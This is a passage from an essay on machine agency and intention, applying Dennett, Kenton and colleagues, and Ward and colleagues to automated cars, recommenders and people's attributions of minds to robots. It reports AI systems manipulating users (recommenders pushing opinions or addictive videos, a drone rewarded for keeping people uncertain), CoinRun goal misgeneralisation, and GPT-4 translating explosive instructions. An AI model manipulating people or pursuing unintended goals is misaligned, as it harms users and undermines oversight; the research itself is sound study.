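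A thermostat is a borderline case in this approach, because "heat the room when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. A neural network that plays Go is more clearly an agent, even if it never searches ahead, because its mechanical description is a vast list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short. By the same reasoning, the car that learned by trial and error to cut into short gaps might count as an agent, although nothing in it represents other drivers' braking. Someone who holds an inner-state view would find that harder to accept.

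### Four choices of frame

For Orseau and colleagues, the observer already knows which system she is watching and what its inputs and outputs are. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is itself a choice, and one of four that we have to make before we can say whether something is an agent. Their four conditions for agency come largely from the enactive definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, and they call the four choices together a *reference frame*:

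- *Boundary.* We have to decide where the system ends. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we might count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. We could similarly draw the boundary around the whole car, or around the planning program alone, so that even the wheels belong to its environment.
- *Source of action.* A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over moves, but the movement starts elsewhere. In less obvious cases we need a model of what causes what, and the answer can depend on which variables we put into it. A model that begins with the planning program may make the car the source of the merge, while one that includes the engineers may not.
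- *Goal.* We can describe any behaviour as the pursuit of some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. So we need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
- *Adaptivity.* A *policy* is the rule by which a system selects its action from the information it has. The reactive car does different things in different traffic, which looks adaptive. But its policy may stay the same throughout, and if only a change of policy counts, the car isn't adaptive.

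Having to choose a frame doesn't mean that we could make anything an agent by choosing a suitable one, although calling these choices "arbitrary", as Abel and colleagues do, suggests that we could. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and neither speed is arbitrary. The comparison is imperfect, since physics has a rule for converting one speed into the other and nobody has yet provided such a rule for agency. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that predictive or explanatory power might serve as a principle.

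Prediction does rule out some choices. Any behaviour is consistent with a system wanting nothing, but in the calculation by Orseau and colleagues, that hypothesis would make every move equally probable, so it would do worse than any hypothesis that better predicted the system's next move. A practical purpose can rule out other choices. An engineer deciding which part of the car to change has good reason to draw the boundary around the planning program, even if the woman in the next lane doesn't.

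Enactivists can also reject the first step, because by their definition a cell produces its own boundary. Abel and colleagues show only that observers could draw the boundary elsewhere. Their argument is more convincing for cars, which don't produce their own boundaries.

### Choosing to treat a machine as an agent

Someone who adopts the intentional stance can presumably drop it again. Dennett wrote that a person can, without inconsistency, take the intentional stance as a computer's opponent, the design stance as its redesigner and the physical stance as its repairman. Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argues that treating a machine as an agent can commit us to more than a stance we can drop.

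In Hooker's example, a household robot hasn't done the dishes, and its owner asks why. The robot answers that its joints are beginning to rust and that washing dishes would make this worse. When she asks how it knows, it says that its mechanic found the rust and advised it to stay away from water. Hooker thinks it doesn't matter if the owner knows the robot's program so well that she could have calculated all this in advance. In his view, an action is behaviour that we can explain by its causes and also, reasonably, by reasons the agent offers for it. If the owner can routinely deal with the robot in this way, she can rationally regard it as an agent.

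Hooker then considers whether the robot's owner must regard it as an agent. She might say that she is only playing along with a clever program. He replies that if we choose to interact with machines as agents, and it is rational to explain their behaviour by reasons, we are rationally committed to regarding them as agents. Otherwise we would accept the explanations in practice while denying them in theory. He therefore concludes that the owner shouldn't lie to such a robot for convenience, or throw it away because she wants a new one.

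The argument gives the owner a reason to be consistent, but no new evidence about the robot. She could also become consistent by changing how she deals with it. Or she could rely on its answers as she relies on a fuel gauge, without regarding them as its reasons. Hooker would have to show that the owner does more than this, which is plausible if she argues with the robot about whether rust is a good enough excuse.

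Hooker's conclusion doesn't apply to the motorway case. The woman has to take account of the merging car, so she hasn't chosen to treat it as an agent, and it gives her no reasons. Hooker's standard is also stricter than Dennett's. He denies that a mosquito is an agent, because we can't reasonably suppose that it deliberated about biting him, while Dennett thinks the intentional stance works even on clams.

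### Usefulness and truth

A description can be useful without being true. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths, and this helped him protect a water pump. Nobody concludes from this that lightning wants anything. Critics therefore suspect that Dennett has explained when it is convenient to talk about beliefs, but not whether beliefs exist.

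Some of Dennett's own statements encourage this suspicion. Stephen Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes an early passage in which Dennett says that we decide on pragmatic grounds whether a computer is an intentional system, without considering whether it "really" has beliefs. Fodor and Lepore's *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?* quotes his 1987 sketch of an emerging consensus that "strictly speaking, ontologically speaking, there are no such things as beliefs". If that is right, we say little about a system when we say that it has beliefs in the fullest sense.

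Dennett's most careful reply is in *Real Patterns* (1991). Suppose someone has to send a picture made of 900 black and white dots. She can report every dot in turn or, if the picture shows five black bars with some stray dots, describe the bars and list the exceptions. If the second message is shorter, the picture contains a real pattern, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in behaviour. People who bet on these patterns do better than chance, whereas nobody has ever got rich by betting on astrology.

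Dennett also imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. They don't need the intentional stance, but Dennett thinks they would still miss that countless other movements would have carried out the same decision, as with the raised arm in List's example, and that the market would have responded in the same way.

This reply shows that successful prediction depends on something in the world and not only on our convenience, but it doesn't show that the pattern must consist of beliefs. Dennett points out that engineers routinely use Newton's mechanics, although Einstein's is more accurate. Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that match them. Dennett considers some version of that theory likely, but insists that the pattern in behaviour would be real even if the theory were false. A driver deciding whether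 to brake needs only the pattern, but an investigator who wants to know why the car pulled in may also need to know what produced it.

### Rival descriptions

If two observers find different descriptions useful, we may have to say that a machine has certain beliefs for one observer and different beliefs for the other. The problem is worse if a cleverer observer needs no such description. In 1971 Dennett accepted that something is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of whoever is trying to predict it. Ten years later, he called it intolerable that something could be a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one. He argued that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that how well it would work is an objective fact. The probability that Orseau and colleagues calculate is closer to his earlier position.

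Dennett's later position still allows two different interpretations to predict equally well. He imagines Brown and Jones predicting what a woman, Ella, will do. They attribute somewhat different beliefs to her, and each treats the other's successes as noise. Over the years they do equally well, although they sometimes disagree about something as important as whether she will take her own life. Dennett thinks there may then be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. In his view, both patterns exist in her behaviour, and each observer chooses between them on practical grounds.

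He expects such ties to be very rare for people, and compares the problem to breaking a code. The longer the coded text, the less likely it is that two unrelated solutions will both make sense of it. Human behaviour is a very long text compared with a car's driving, and a driver who meets the car once sees only a small part of how it drives. Rival descriptions are therefore a more serious problem for machines than for people.

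### How the view applies to the three cars

The fixed car is like the lectern, because once the woman knows its path, adding that it wants to be in the next lane doesn't help her predict what it will do.

The reactive car is closer to the thermostat. "It crosses when its forecast leaves room" and "it wants to change lanes without getting in anyone's way" are about equally simple and predict much the same behaviour, so we could reasonably use either.

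The case for attributing beliefs and desires is strongest for the influencing car. Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives a reason to prefer the intentional description in cases like this. An animal may seek food in many ways, and a physiologist may find no feature that these share and its other behaviour lacks. They belong together because the animal is seeking food each time. Similarly, the influencing car pulls into a short gap, inches into an intersection and backs up at a four-way stop. These movements have little in common except that, each time, the car wants something and expects another driver to respond in a way that helps.

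An engineer might object that a single formula in the planning program also unites them. That formula picks the move that scores best given the other driver's predicted response, so it is very close to the intentional description written in mathematical notation.

On Dennett's view, this car probably has beliefs and desires, though it would take many encounters to show it. Whether it intended to make the woman brake is harder to settle. One observer might say it wanted her to brake, and another that it wanted the space and expected her to brake. Both would have predicted this merge, but they would disagree about what the car would do if it could get the space without affecting her. If the two descriptions predicted equally well even in cases like that, Dennett would say neither observer was wrong.

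## When an effect on others' decisions is intended and when it is a side effect

To decide whether the influencing car intended to make the woman brake or only to get the space, we need to know what it would have done in other circumstances. Computer scientists have developed two tests. In one, an experimenter changes what the machine's actions lead to and checks whether it acts differently. In the other, the experimenter guarantees an outcome in advance and checks whether the machine still has a reason to do what it did.

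### Changing what an action leads to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. One of the paper's examples is a firm that sets its price to maximize profit. If its customers became more sensitive to price and the firm found out, it would charge a different price. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size may block a pipe as well as any plug an engineer could design. It is not an agent by this definition, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider, and the water would run past it.

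Nobody could discover this just by watching the rock, because it does exactly what a device for stopping water should do. Kenton and colleagues therefore criticise the calculation by Orseau, McGill and Legg for considering only what a system has done. They add that the calculation can reveal little when a system has only a few options, because a plain description of its behaviour is already very short. A merge is close to that case, because the car either crosses or doesn't.

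Kenton and colleagues show how an experimenter could run the causal test by imagining a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Setting off to the right therefore gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time, and setting off to the left only 30%. If the experimenter either makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way or usually puts the cheese on the left, a mouse that has learned of the change will set off to the left.

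The mouse's choice depends on both the ice and the cheese. To find out whether it cares where it ends up apart from getting cheese, the experimenter can make cheese equally likely on every square. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared where it ended up only as a way of getting cheese. The experimenter must give the mouse a chance to learn about each change. If she alters the ice for a single run, the mouse will set off to the right as usual, and she will learn nothing about its reasons.

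The test can therefore show which effects a system's behaviour depends on, as well as whether the system is an agent. The reactive car's program would choose a different path if it had information that the steering was responding badly. The car may pass the test for its own position on the road but fail it for the woman's response.

### Thermostats and trained systems

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is too cold, which now makes the room colder. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt, Kenton and colleagues conclude that it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the heater, they would probably have built a different thermostat. The thermostat and the process that created it therefore do adapt when considered together, which makes the combination an agent by this definition.

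The same reasoning applies to most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its policy to collect more of a numerical reward. If its actions had produced different effects during training, it would have learned a different policy. Once the engineers stop training it, its policy stays the same even if the world changes. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the system and its training process together as an agent, but generally not the trained system alone.

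Including the training process helps us judge whether a system is likely to push people in some direction, because a frozen policy can go on doing what training favoured. It is less helpful for deciding whose aim this was. A plumber who blocks a pipe with a rock would choose a bigger rock for a wider pipe, so the plumber and the rock together also pass the test, but the aim is clearly the plumber's. The aim is harder to attribute in reinforcement learning, because the engineers choose the reward but may never have considered the behaviour that earns it.

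The car that learned by trial and error to cut into short gaps isn't by itself aiming to make other drivers brake, since it would keep cutting in if they all stopped yielding. But it would have learned a different habit if nobody had yielded during training, so the car and its training process together were responding to the fact that people brake.

Kenton and colleagues found a similar problem in a proposal for making recommender systems safer. A system that earns a reward for clicks might push its users towards extreme opinions, because people with extreme opinions click more predictably. Tom Everitt and others had suggested rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. The system would then seem to earn no extra reward for changing anyone's opinions.

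But this depends on how the engineers build the model. If they fit it to past clicks, they are using data that already reflect how people changed in response to recommendations. If people had changed differently, the model would predict different clicks, and the system would learn to recommend different things. On this interpretation, the system's influence on opinions is goal-directed, even though the engineers tried to leave changed opinions out of its reward.

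### Guaranteeing the outcome

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define the intention *with which* an agent acts, Anscombe's third heading. By their simplest definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under a different action would make that action just as good for the agent.

In their first example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to cause the payment. If something else were going to destroy Alice's car anyway, he would still want the fire. Destroying her car was therefore a side effect, although he foresaw it. (Lawyers call the kind of intention in this definition direct intent, and also recognise a broader kind that covers almost certain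 side effects.)

The simple definition can fail when someone has several reasons. Ward and colleagues describe a woman who donates to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and reduce her tax. None of these reasons would be enough alone. Suppose, for illustration, that each benefit is worth 5 to her and the donation costs her 6, so donating is worth 9 overall. If the tax office gave her the reduction anyway, keeping her money would be worth only 5, so she would still donate. The simple definition therefore implies that she didn't intend to reduce her tax. By the same reasoning, it implies that she didn't intend to help people or look good to her friends.

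The second version of the definition solves this by letting us guarantee several outcomes together. Any two of the benefits are worth 10, which is more than enough to make keeping the money as good as donating. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intended all three. Donating also puts her on the charity's mailing list, which she doesn't care about. To exclude side effects like this, Ward and colleagues require that the set of outcomes would no longer be enough if we left any of them out.

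The third version deals with chance. A spy in an enemy navy sends signals to lead its submarines into minefields. Sometimes a signal fails to arrive, and the submarine picks a direction at random and sails into the mines anyway. The spy wanted this, but he didn't intentionally cause it. So Ward and colleagues say that an agent intends an outcome in particular *settings*, where a setting specifies how each chance event turns out.

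To state the full definition, let π be the policy the agent follows, π′ an alternative it could have followed, and *U* its utility. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes *Y* in the settings *W* if

E[*U* under π] ≤ E[*U* under π′, with *Y* in *W* fixed as they would be under π]

and if the inequality would fail with any of the outcomes or settings left out. E stands for the expected value, the average over all settings weighted by their probability.

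Ward and colleagues apply this to a system that recommends videos. A user wants either comedy or drama, with equal probability, and the system receives this preference as input. It can show comedy, drama or something addictive that the user will watch whichever he wanted. It scores 1 if he watches and 0 if he doesn't. Suppose it always shows the addictive video. If he were certain to watch anyway, any other policy would score just as well, so the system intends him to watch. But if he falls asleep with the app running, and the system scores this as watching, it didn't intend that, because it would have happened whatever the system recommended.

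A system that always matched the user's taste would also score 1 every time, and it would intend the same outcome. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish manipulating a user from serving him well. It can explain why the system preferred addictive videos to a worse policy, such as showing everyone comedy, but not why it chose them over matching his taste. Those two policies are already equally good, so no outcome has to be guaranteed to make them equal.

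### Which result the agent was after

This definition amends one that Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner published in 2018. They started with the intention to *influence* something, and they too tested for it by guaranteeing the agent's effect. But we can know what an agent intends to influence without knowing which result it intends. When a robot surgeon operates on a patient who would otherwise die, it intends to influence whether he lives. We would also like to say it intends him to live, even if the operation fails.

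So Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner added two conditions. An agent that intends to influence something intends a particular result if its policy could lead to that result and no other possible result would be better for the agent. Ward and colleagues object that the best possible result may be one the agent can't affect. Suppose the recommender scores highest when the user falls asleep with the app on. Under the older definition, it intends the user's watching when he is asleep, but not when its recommendation keeps him watching.

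The newer definition reverses both results. Ward and colleagues prove that, by their definition, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in its own model of the world, so the agent's beliefs matter. In one of their examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't cause it intentionally.

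### The merge in numbers

The numbers in this example of the merge are illustrative. The influencing car can nudge into the woman's lane or wait with its indicator on. Its program scores the outcome at 10 if she yields and the car gets its space, and at 0 if she doesn't. She yields in 80% of situations if the car nudges in and in 20% if it waits. The 20% lie within the 80%, because whenever she would yield to a waiting car, she would also yield to one that nudges in.

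| | Nudging is worth | Waiting is worth |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 8 | 2 |
| She is certain to yield to a waiting car in the other 60% | 8 | 8 |
| The driver behind her is certain to brake | 8 | 2 |
| The two yielding rates are the other way round | 2 | 8 |

The car nudges. To find out whether it intended her to yield, we suppose that she would also yield if it waited, in the 60% of situations where nudging makes the difference. Waiting would then be worth 8, the same as nudging. If we supposed this in any fewer situations, waiting would still be worth less. So the car intended her to yield in those 60%. In the 20% where she would have let it in anyway, the car got the outcome it preferred but did not intentionally cause it. In the remaining 20%, she holds her speed whatever the car does.

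When she brakes, the driver behind her may have to brake too. The program gives his braking no value. If we guarantee that he brakes, waiting is still worth only 2. His braking is therefore a side effect, even if it is as predictable as hers. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if there is a causal path from its decision, through that outcome, to something it values. No such path exists here because nothing the car values depends on whether the second driver brakes.

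The causal test uses the last row of the table. Suppose the woman resents pushy cars, so that she yields in 20% of situations if the car nudges and in 80% if it waits. The influencing car now waits. The fixed car still crosses at its set point. The reactive car doesn't change its policy either, because its model doesn't include her responses to the car. Nothing it does makes her brake in that model, so it can't intend her to brake under Ward and colleagues' definition.

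Like the mouse, the influencing car needs information about the change. The car will wait if its program learns the new yielding rates or an engineer enters them. If the program still predicts that nudging works, the car will keep nudging, much as the thermostat kept switching on the rewired heater.

The two observers disagreed about what the car wanted. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the car intended both to get the space and for her to brake, because her braking was its means of getting the space. Ward and colleagues consider this a strength of the definition, since someone who intends an end also intends the steps needed to reach it.

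The two observers could settle their disagreement by doing what the experimenter did with the cheese. Suppose the space will be open to the car whether or not she brakes. If the car then stops taking account of how she will respond, it wanted only the space. If it still chooses whichever move will make her brake, it also wanted her to brake as an end in itself.

### Robots built to influence people

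The planner that Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues introduced in 2016 can treat a driver's reaction as either a means or an end, depending on how it scores outcomes. Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues used it to rearrange simulated traffic in *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018). In their model, automated cars can follow one another more closely than they can follow human drivers, so more vehicles fit on a road if the automated ones drive together. An automated car might slow down in front of an impatient driver so that she changes lanes and other automated cars can close up. She would help increase the road's capacity, probably without knowing it.

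To keep the calculation manageable, each automated car calculates its influence on only one human driver and treats everyone else's actions as fixed. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, it therefore can't intend to affect the other drivers' actions. Even if it held up a long line of traffic and its engineers foresaw this, the car would have caused the delays only as a side effect. Engineers can thus turn an intended effect into a side effect by simplifying the program, without reducing the effect.

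In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022), Sagheb, Mun and colleagues tested what happens when people meet a car like this repeatedly. The car's score rose when the human driver slowed down and fell if the cars collided, so slowing her was an end in itself. The program chose its moves as if she would respond in whatever way was best for her and as if every encounter were the first.

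Ten people drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals. Another 45 took part online, watching the start of each encounter and then choosing whether to yield or try to pass. Everyone met the automated car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. They earned points for making progress, staying on the road and avoiding collisions.

The car influenced people at first, but the effect faded. The online group passed it significantly more often in their last encounters than in their first, and the people at the wheel got significantly further along the road. All the drivers had practised without the automated car until they reached expert scores, so the change probably wasn't just due to better driving. The online group showed no significant change at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded from the start, perhaps because they thought they had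 the right of way.

The car kept driving the same way after the yielding rates changed. It was an influencing car, but its prediction of how other drivers would respond was no longer accurate, and it had no way to correct the prediction. By the causal test, the car alone wasn't an agent with respect to changes of this kind.

Sagheb and colleagues thought a robot might keep its influence if people found it harder to predict. In a second experiment, 11 people walked back and forth across a room while a drone flew across their path. They met each of two versions of the drone 25 times. One always gave way when a person came within a fixed distance, while the other varied this distance at random and spent significantly less time backing away.

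The second drone varied its behaviour because its score included a bonus for keeping people unsure whether it wanted to avoid collisions. If people had been guaranteed to stay unsure whatever it did, it would have had no reason to do so. By Ward and colleagues' definition, then, this drone intended to affect what people believed as well as what they did.

In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) gave an automated car a model of how drivers adapt. Earlier cars designed to influence drivers used a fixed function, *h*(*a*), which predicted the same response every time the car made the same move. The new planner allows *h* to change, partly because of the car's past moves. It estimates how defensively or aggressively a driver is driving and the rules by which this changes, and it takes future encounters into account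 when choosing a move.

Twenty people drove a simulated car alongside the new planner, an earlier planner, and a version of the earlier planner with random variation in its moves. They met each one 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. All three influenced people at the start. The drivers learned to get past both versions of the earlier planner, but by the end the new one was still slowing them on the highway and crossing ahead of them at the intersection. The drivers also found the new planner harder to predict and said they changed their driving more because of it.

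The experiments were small, and the participants were mostly young and had little at stake except points. The statistics in the 2025 paper also suggest that Sagheb and colleagues analysed each person's 30 encounters as if they were independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are. Still, influence faded in both groups in the first driving experiment, and drivers learned to get past the same kind of planner in the later one. The evidence that people adapt is therefore stronger than the evidence that the new planner can keep influencing them as they adapt, which comes from one experiment.

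Sagheb and colleagues describe influence as "intentional change", but their formal definition is looser. A robot's new policy is influential if it gives the robot more reward than the old one did and people also behave differently in response to it. The definition doesn't require the robot to get more reward *because* people behave differently. Suppose a car saves time by moving to an emptier lane, and this startles a driver there into slowing down. This meets both conditions, even though the driver's slowing down didn't help the car.

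### Influence without regard to aims

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether an effect was intended. A regulator may only want to know how much a company can change what people do. *Performative Power* (2022), by Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner, proposes a measure of this, mainly for digital platforms. A company's *performative power* is the largest average change it could cause in the people its algorithm affects, across the different ways it could run that algorithm.

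In 60% of situations in the merging example, a company can change whether the woman yields by setting its cars either to nudge or to wait. The figure would be the same if the company used fixed cars that crossed at the same point and she responded in the same way. We could also include the driver behind her, whose braking was only a side effect.

We can measure performative power without knowing what a machine values or whether it chooses well, but we have to estimate how people would respond to things the company hasn't done. The measure is close to Soltanzadeh's idea of agency as impact, but it doesn't imply that whatever has an impact is an agent. It also doesn't show whether anyone intended the impact, and a company could have a great deal of performative power without ever using it.

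### Where the tests can go wrong

In the merge example, we knew what the car's program was trying to maximize because we were given its score. With a trained system, the score the engineers used may differ from what the system learned to pursue. Researchers trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game where the player has to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the program went past it and kept going to the end. Anyone who had relied on the score would have concluded that the program intended to get the coin.

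Ward and colleagues therefore propose a second version of their definition, which relies only on behaviour. Researchers guarantee an outcome and see whether the system then behaves differently. When they put the coin right in front of the CoinRun program, it still headed for the end of the level, so getting the coin was not enough of a reason for its behaviour. Another program, trained with the coin in many places, no longer headed for the end when the coin was right in front of it, so by this version of the definition it had intended to get the coin.

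The behavioural version is certain to agree with the original only if the system responds to every change in the best possible way and doesn't stick to its first choice when another is equally good. If we guarantee that the woman yields, for example, waiting becomes as good as nudging. A car that stuck to its first choice would go on nudging, and we would wrongly conclude that it hadn't intended her to yield. Real systems also respond imperfectly in other ways, so a failure to adapt may mean only that the system is bad at adapting.

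A change in behaviour can be misleading too. Ward and colleagues tried their test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told him to call for emergency help. When he said an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests that it had intended to get him medical help, since it did something else once help was certain.

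The same test gave a stranger result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4. The model translated them, but it refused when he added that he already knew how to make C-4. By the behavioural definition, it had intended him to learn how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until he named the explosive. Or the extra sentence may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In either case, the extra sentence was supposed to guarantee that he knew how to make C-4, but it also changed something else.

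For systems that adapt during use, it is also unclear what counts as a change of policy. GPT-4's training was over before these conversations began, so it resembles the frozen systems that Kenton and colleagues generally don't count as agents. But Ward and colleagues treat it as approximately an agent because it adapted to what users told it. Its policy never changed if "policy" means the complete rule that leads from a conversation to a reply, but it did change if "policy" means how GPT-4 deals with one kind of request. The planner that learns how drivers adapt raises the same question, since it may be following a single rule that includes the learning.

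Abel and colleagues described this choice when they argued that agency depends on a frame of reference. The results of the causal test also depend on what we include in our model. Kenton and colleagues point out that we may mistake a means for an end if we leave the end out. If our model of the merge included the woman's braking but not the space, we would conclude that the car valued her braking for its own sake.

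Kenton and colleagues' procedure can also miss influence that works through a reputation. Suppose a company's cars never give way, and drivers who know this leave room before a car has made any move. The drivers are yielding because of the car's policy, not because of any single action it takes. Kenton and colleagues describe an abstract case like this, in which one agent's actions don't affect its own reward, but its policy changes what another agent does, which does affect the reward. Their procedure fails to identify the first agent's decision as a decision. A fixed car could acquire such a reputation as easily as an influencing one. If the company had programmed it never to give way so that drivers would leave room, the company would have intended the effect even though the car did not.

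## How people attribute intentions to machines

The tests for intended effects require examining a machine's program, or changing its circumstances and watching what it does. The woman on the motorway can do neither, but when a car pulls into a short gap ahead of her, she may decide at once that it meant to make her brake.

People's judgements about a machine's agency and intentions matter most to relational and interpretive views. If agency is a status that people grant, as relational views hold, these judgements help to settle which machines have it. If having intentions depends on which description best predicts behaviour, as interpretive views hold, it is relevant that people so readily describe machines as having intentions. We therefore need to know what people are responding to, which could be the machine itself, its effect on them, or the way someone has described it.

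### Moving shapes

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film in which two triangles and a circle move around a box. They asked 34 students to write down what happened, and all but one described the shapes as living beings. Freire, Nahon and colleagues recount in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) that viewers saw a social scene of pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. Later researchers found that even simple patterns of motion can look goal-directed.

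Heider and Simmel arranged every movement in the film, so any intentions behind it were theirs. Viewers' descriptions of a triangle chasing something made good sense of what was on the screen, but the shapes themselves had no intentions.

One explanation for this tendency is evolutionary. Justin Barrett, who studies the cognitive origins of religion, proposed that humans have a "hyperactive" mechanism for detecting agents. Mistaking a wind-blown bush for a predator wastes a little energy, while the opposite mistake can be fatal. Suppose being caught is 100 times as harmful to an animal as running away. The animal should then run whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%, even though it will often be running from bushes.

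It is hard to test whether evolution worked this way, but a driver today faces similar risks. She loses a few seconds if she wrongly assumes that a car is about to push in, but she may crash if she wrongly assumes that it will hold back. We can therefore infer little from her readiness to brake about how likely she thinks the car is to push in, and even less about whether it intends to.

### Describing robots in mental terms

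People are also willing to describe robots as having minds, though their willingness depends on what they are asked. In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) showed 90 participants pictures and descriptions of eight behaviours, performed by either a person or a humanoid robot. Participants judged the person's and the robot's behaviours similarly, including how intentional they seemed.

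Stuart and Kneer's *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) reviews many similar studies. In one survey of 2,399 people, respondents credited a social robot with more capacity for planning, self-control and thought than a chimpanzee, a dog or a baby. In another study, 20 people interacted with a computer, two robots and a person while lying in a brain scanner. The brain areas people usually use to think about other minds were more active the more humanlike the partner was.

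Jaime Banks gave people standard tests of how they reason about minds and found that they attributed mental states equally to robots and humans that showed the same social cues and behaviour. But when she asked outright whether a particular robot had a mind, about 60% said no. Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle found that people explained a robot's behaviour by its beliefs and desires, as they would a person's, but mentioned its wants and needs less often. People who accept that a computer can produce art are still unwilling to say that it has artistic intentions.

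People can explain what a robot does in mental terms and still deny that it has a mind. Many people do this when they call a printer stubborn, and Gell did it when he talked about his Toyota.

Observers also respond to how an effect seems to have come about. Van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019), in *When robots appear to have a mind*, studied reactions to small humanoid robots that failed at something. People attributed significantly more agency to the robot, and held it somewhat more responsible, when the failure seemed to come from a lack of effort rather than a lack of ability. The robot failed in both cases, so the failure alone can't explain the difference. An inner-state theorist might welcome this result because the observers were looking for something behind the behaviour, though an engineer could make a robot look lazy without giving it anything like a capacity for effort.

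Explaining how an AI system works doesn't necessarily make people attribute less of a mind to it. Daniel Shank and Alyssa DeSanti gave participants stories in which AI systems caused harm. Participants who also read about the system's algorithm rated it as having more of a mind than those who didn't.

What people attribute to a machine also varies from person to person. Anicker and Flaßhoff found that some people treat the same chatbot as an agent and others do not. Freire and colleagues describe research by Nicolas Spatola and others on how animistic beliefs, such as the belief that objects have spirits, affect people's views of robots. Among East Asian participants, these beliefs made people more likely to attribute thought to a robot but had no effect on whether they attributed emotion. Among Western participants, it was the other way round.

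A sociologist can easily report such disagreements. They are more awkward for anyone who thinks something is an agent because people treat it as one, since the chatbot would then be an agent for some users and not for others.

### The robot and the groundwater

Stuart and Kneer tested whether people who attribute knowledge to a robot really mean it. They recruited participants in the United States and kept 513 after excluding those who were inattentive or too quick. Each read one version of a story in which "Jarvis" manages a company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot that could make its own decisions.

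Jarvis knew about the pollution in only half the versions. The weather also varied, so that either a dry season left many people seriously ill or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered.

Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether Jarvis knew that it would pollute the water and whether it wanted to. Their ratings of knowledge matched what the story said Jarvis knew, for all three kinds of agent. Their ratings of wanting were higher when Jarvis knew, but stayed below the midpoint in every version. The kind of agent made no significant difference overall to either rating.

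To test whether people were speaking loosely about the robot, Stuart and Kneer offered more cautious wordings on a single screen, including "knew" in quotation marks and "had information". Participants did not prefer these wordings for the robot in particular, as they should have if they had meant only that it contained the relevant data. Stuart and Kneer take this to support their *slippery slope* hypothesis, that people adopt the intentional stance because it is a convenient way to deal with a goal-directed machine, and then slide into attributing real mental states to it.

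The evidence for the slide is weaker than it looks. Participants had read in the story that Jarvis "knows this", so those who agreed that the robot knew may only have been repeating it. They could also agree with all four wordings, since they didn't have to choose between them. The experiment shows that people don't object to saying a robot knows something, but it doesn't show that they have a settled belief about its mind.

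The ratings of desire are more informative, because the story didn't specify what Jarvis wanted. Even when Jarvis knew about the pollution, participants were reluctant to infer that the robot wanted it. They seem to have distinguished what it foresaw from what it wanted, as the definition of a side effect requires.

Participants judged the agents similarly, with one exception. When Jarvis knew of the danger and people fell ill, participants attributed less knowledge to the robot than to the employee. When rain prevented the harm, they attributed about the same amount to each. Only the weather differed between the two cases, and the worse outcome made the robot seem to know less. Stuart and Kneer suggest that after serious harm, people want to find a human who will take responsibility. They didn't predict this result, so it needs to be replicated before we rely on it. But it doesn't support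 the idea that a machine seems more like an agent the more it affects people.

### Harm, help and the Knobe effect

Stuart and Kneer asked about the robot's knowledge and desire, but not whether it polluted the water *intentionally*. In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe reported a peculiar result from a survey of 78 people in a Manhattan park, which asked whether a human had acted intentionally.

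In Knobe's story, a company chairman hears that a new plan will raise profits and harm the environment. He says he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profit. The company goes ahead, and the environment suffers. Most respondents (82%) said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. In the other version, the plan helps the environment, and the chairman is just as indifferent. This time 77% said he did *not* help it intentionally.

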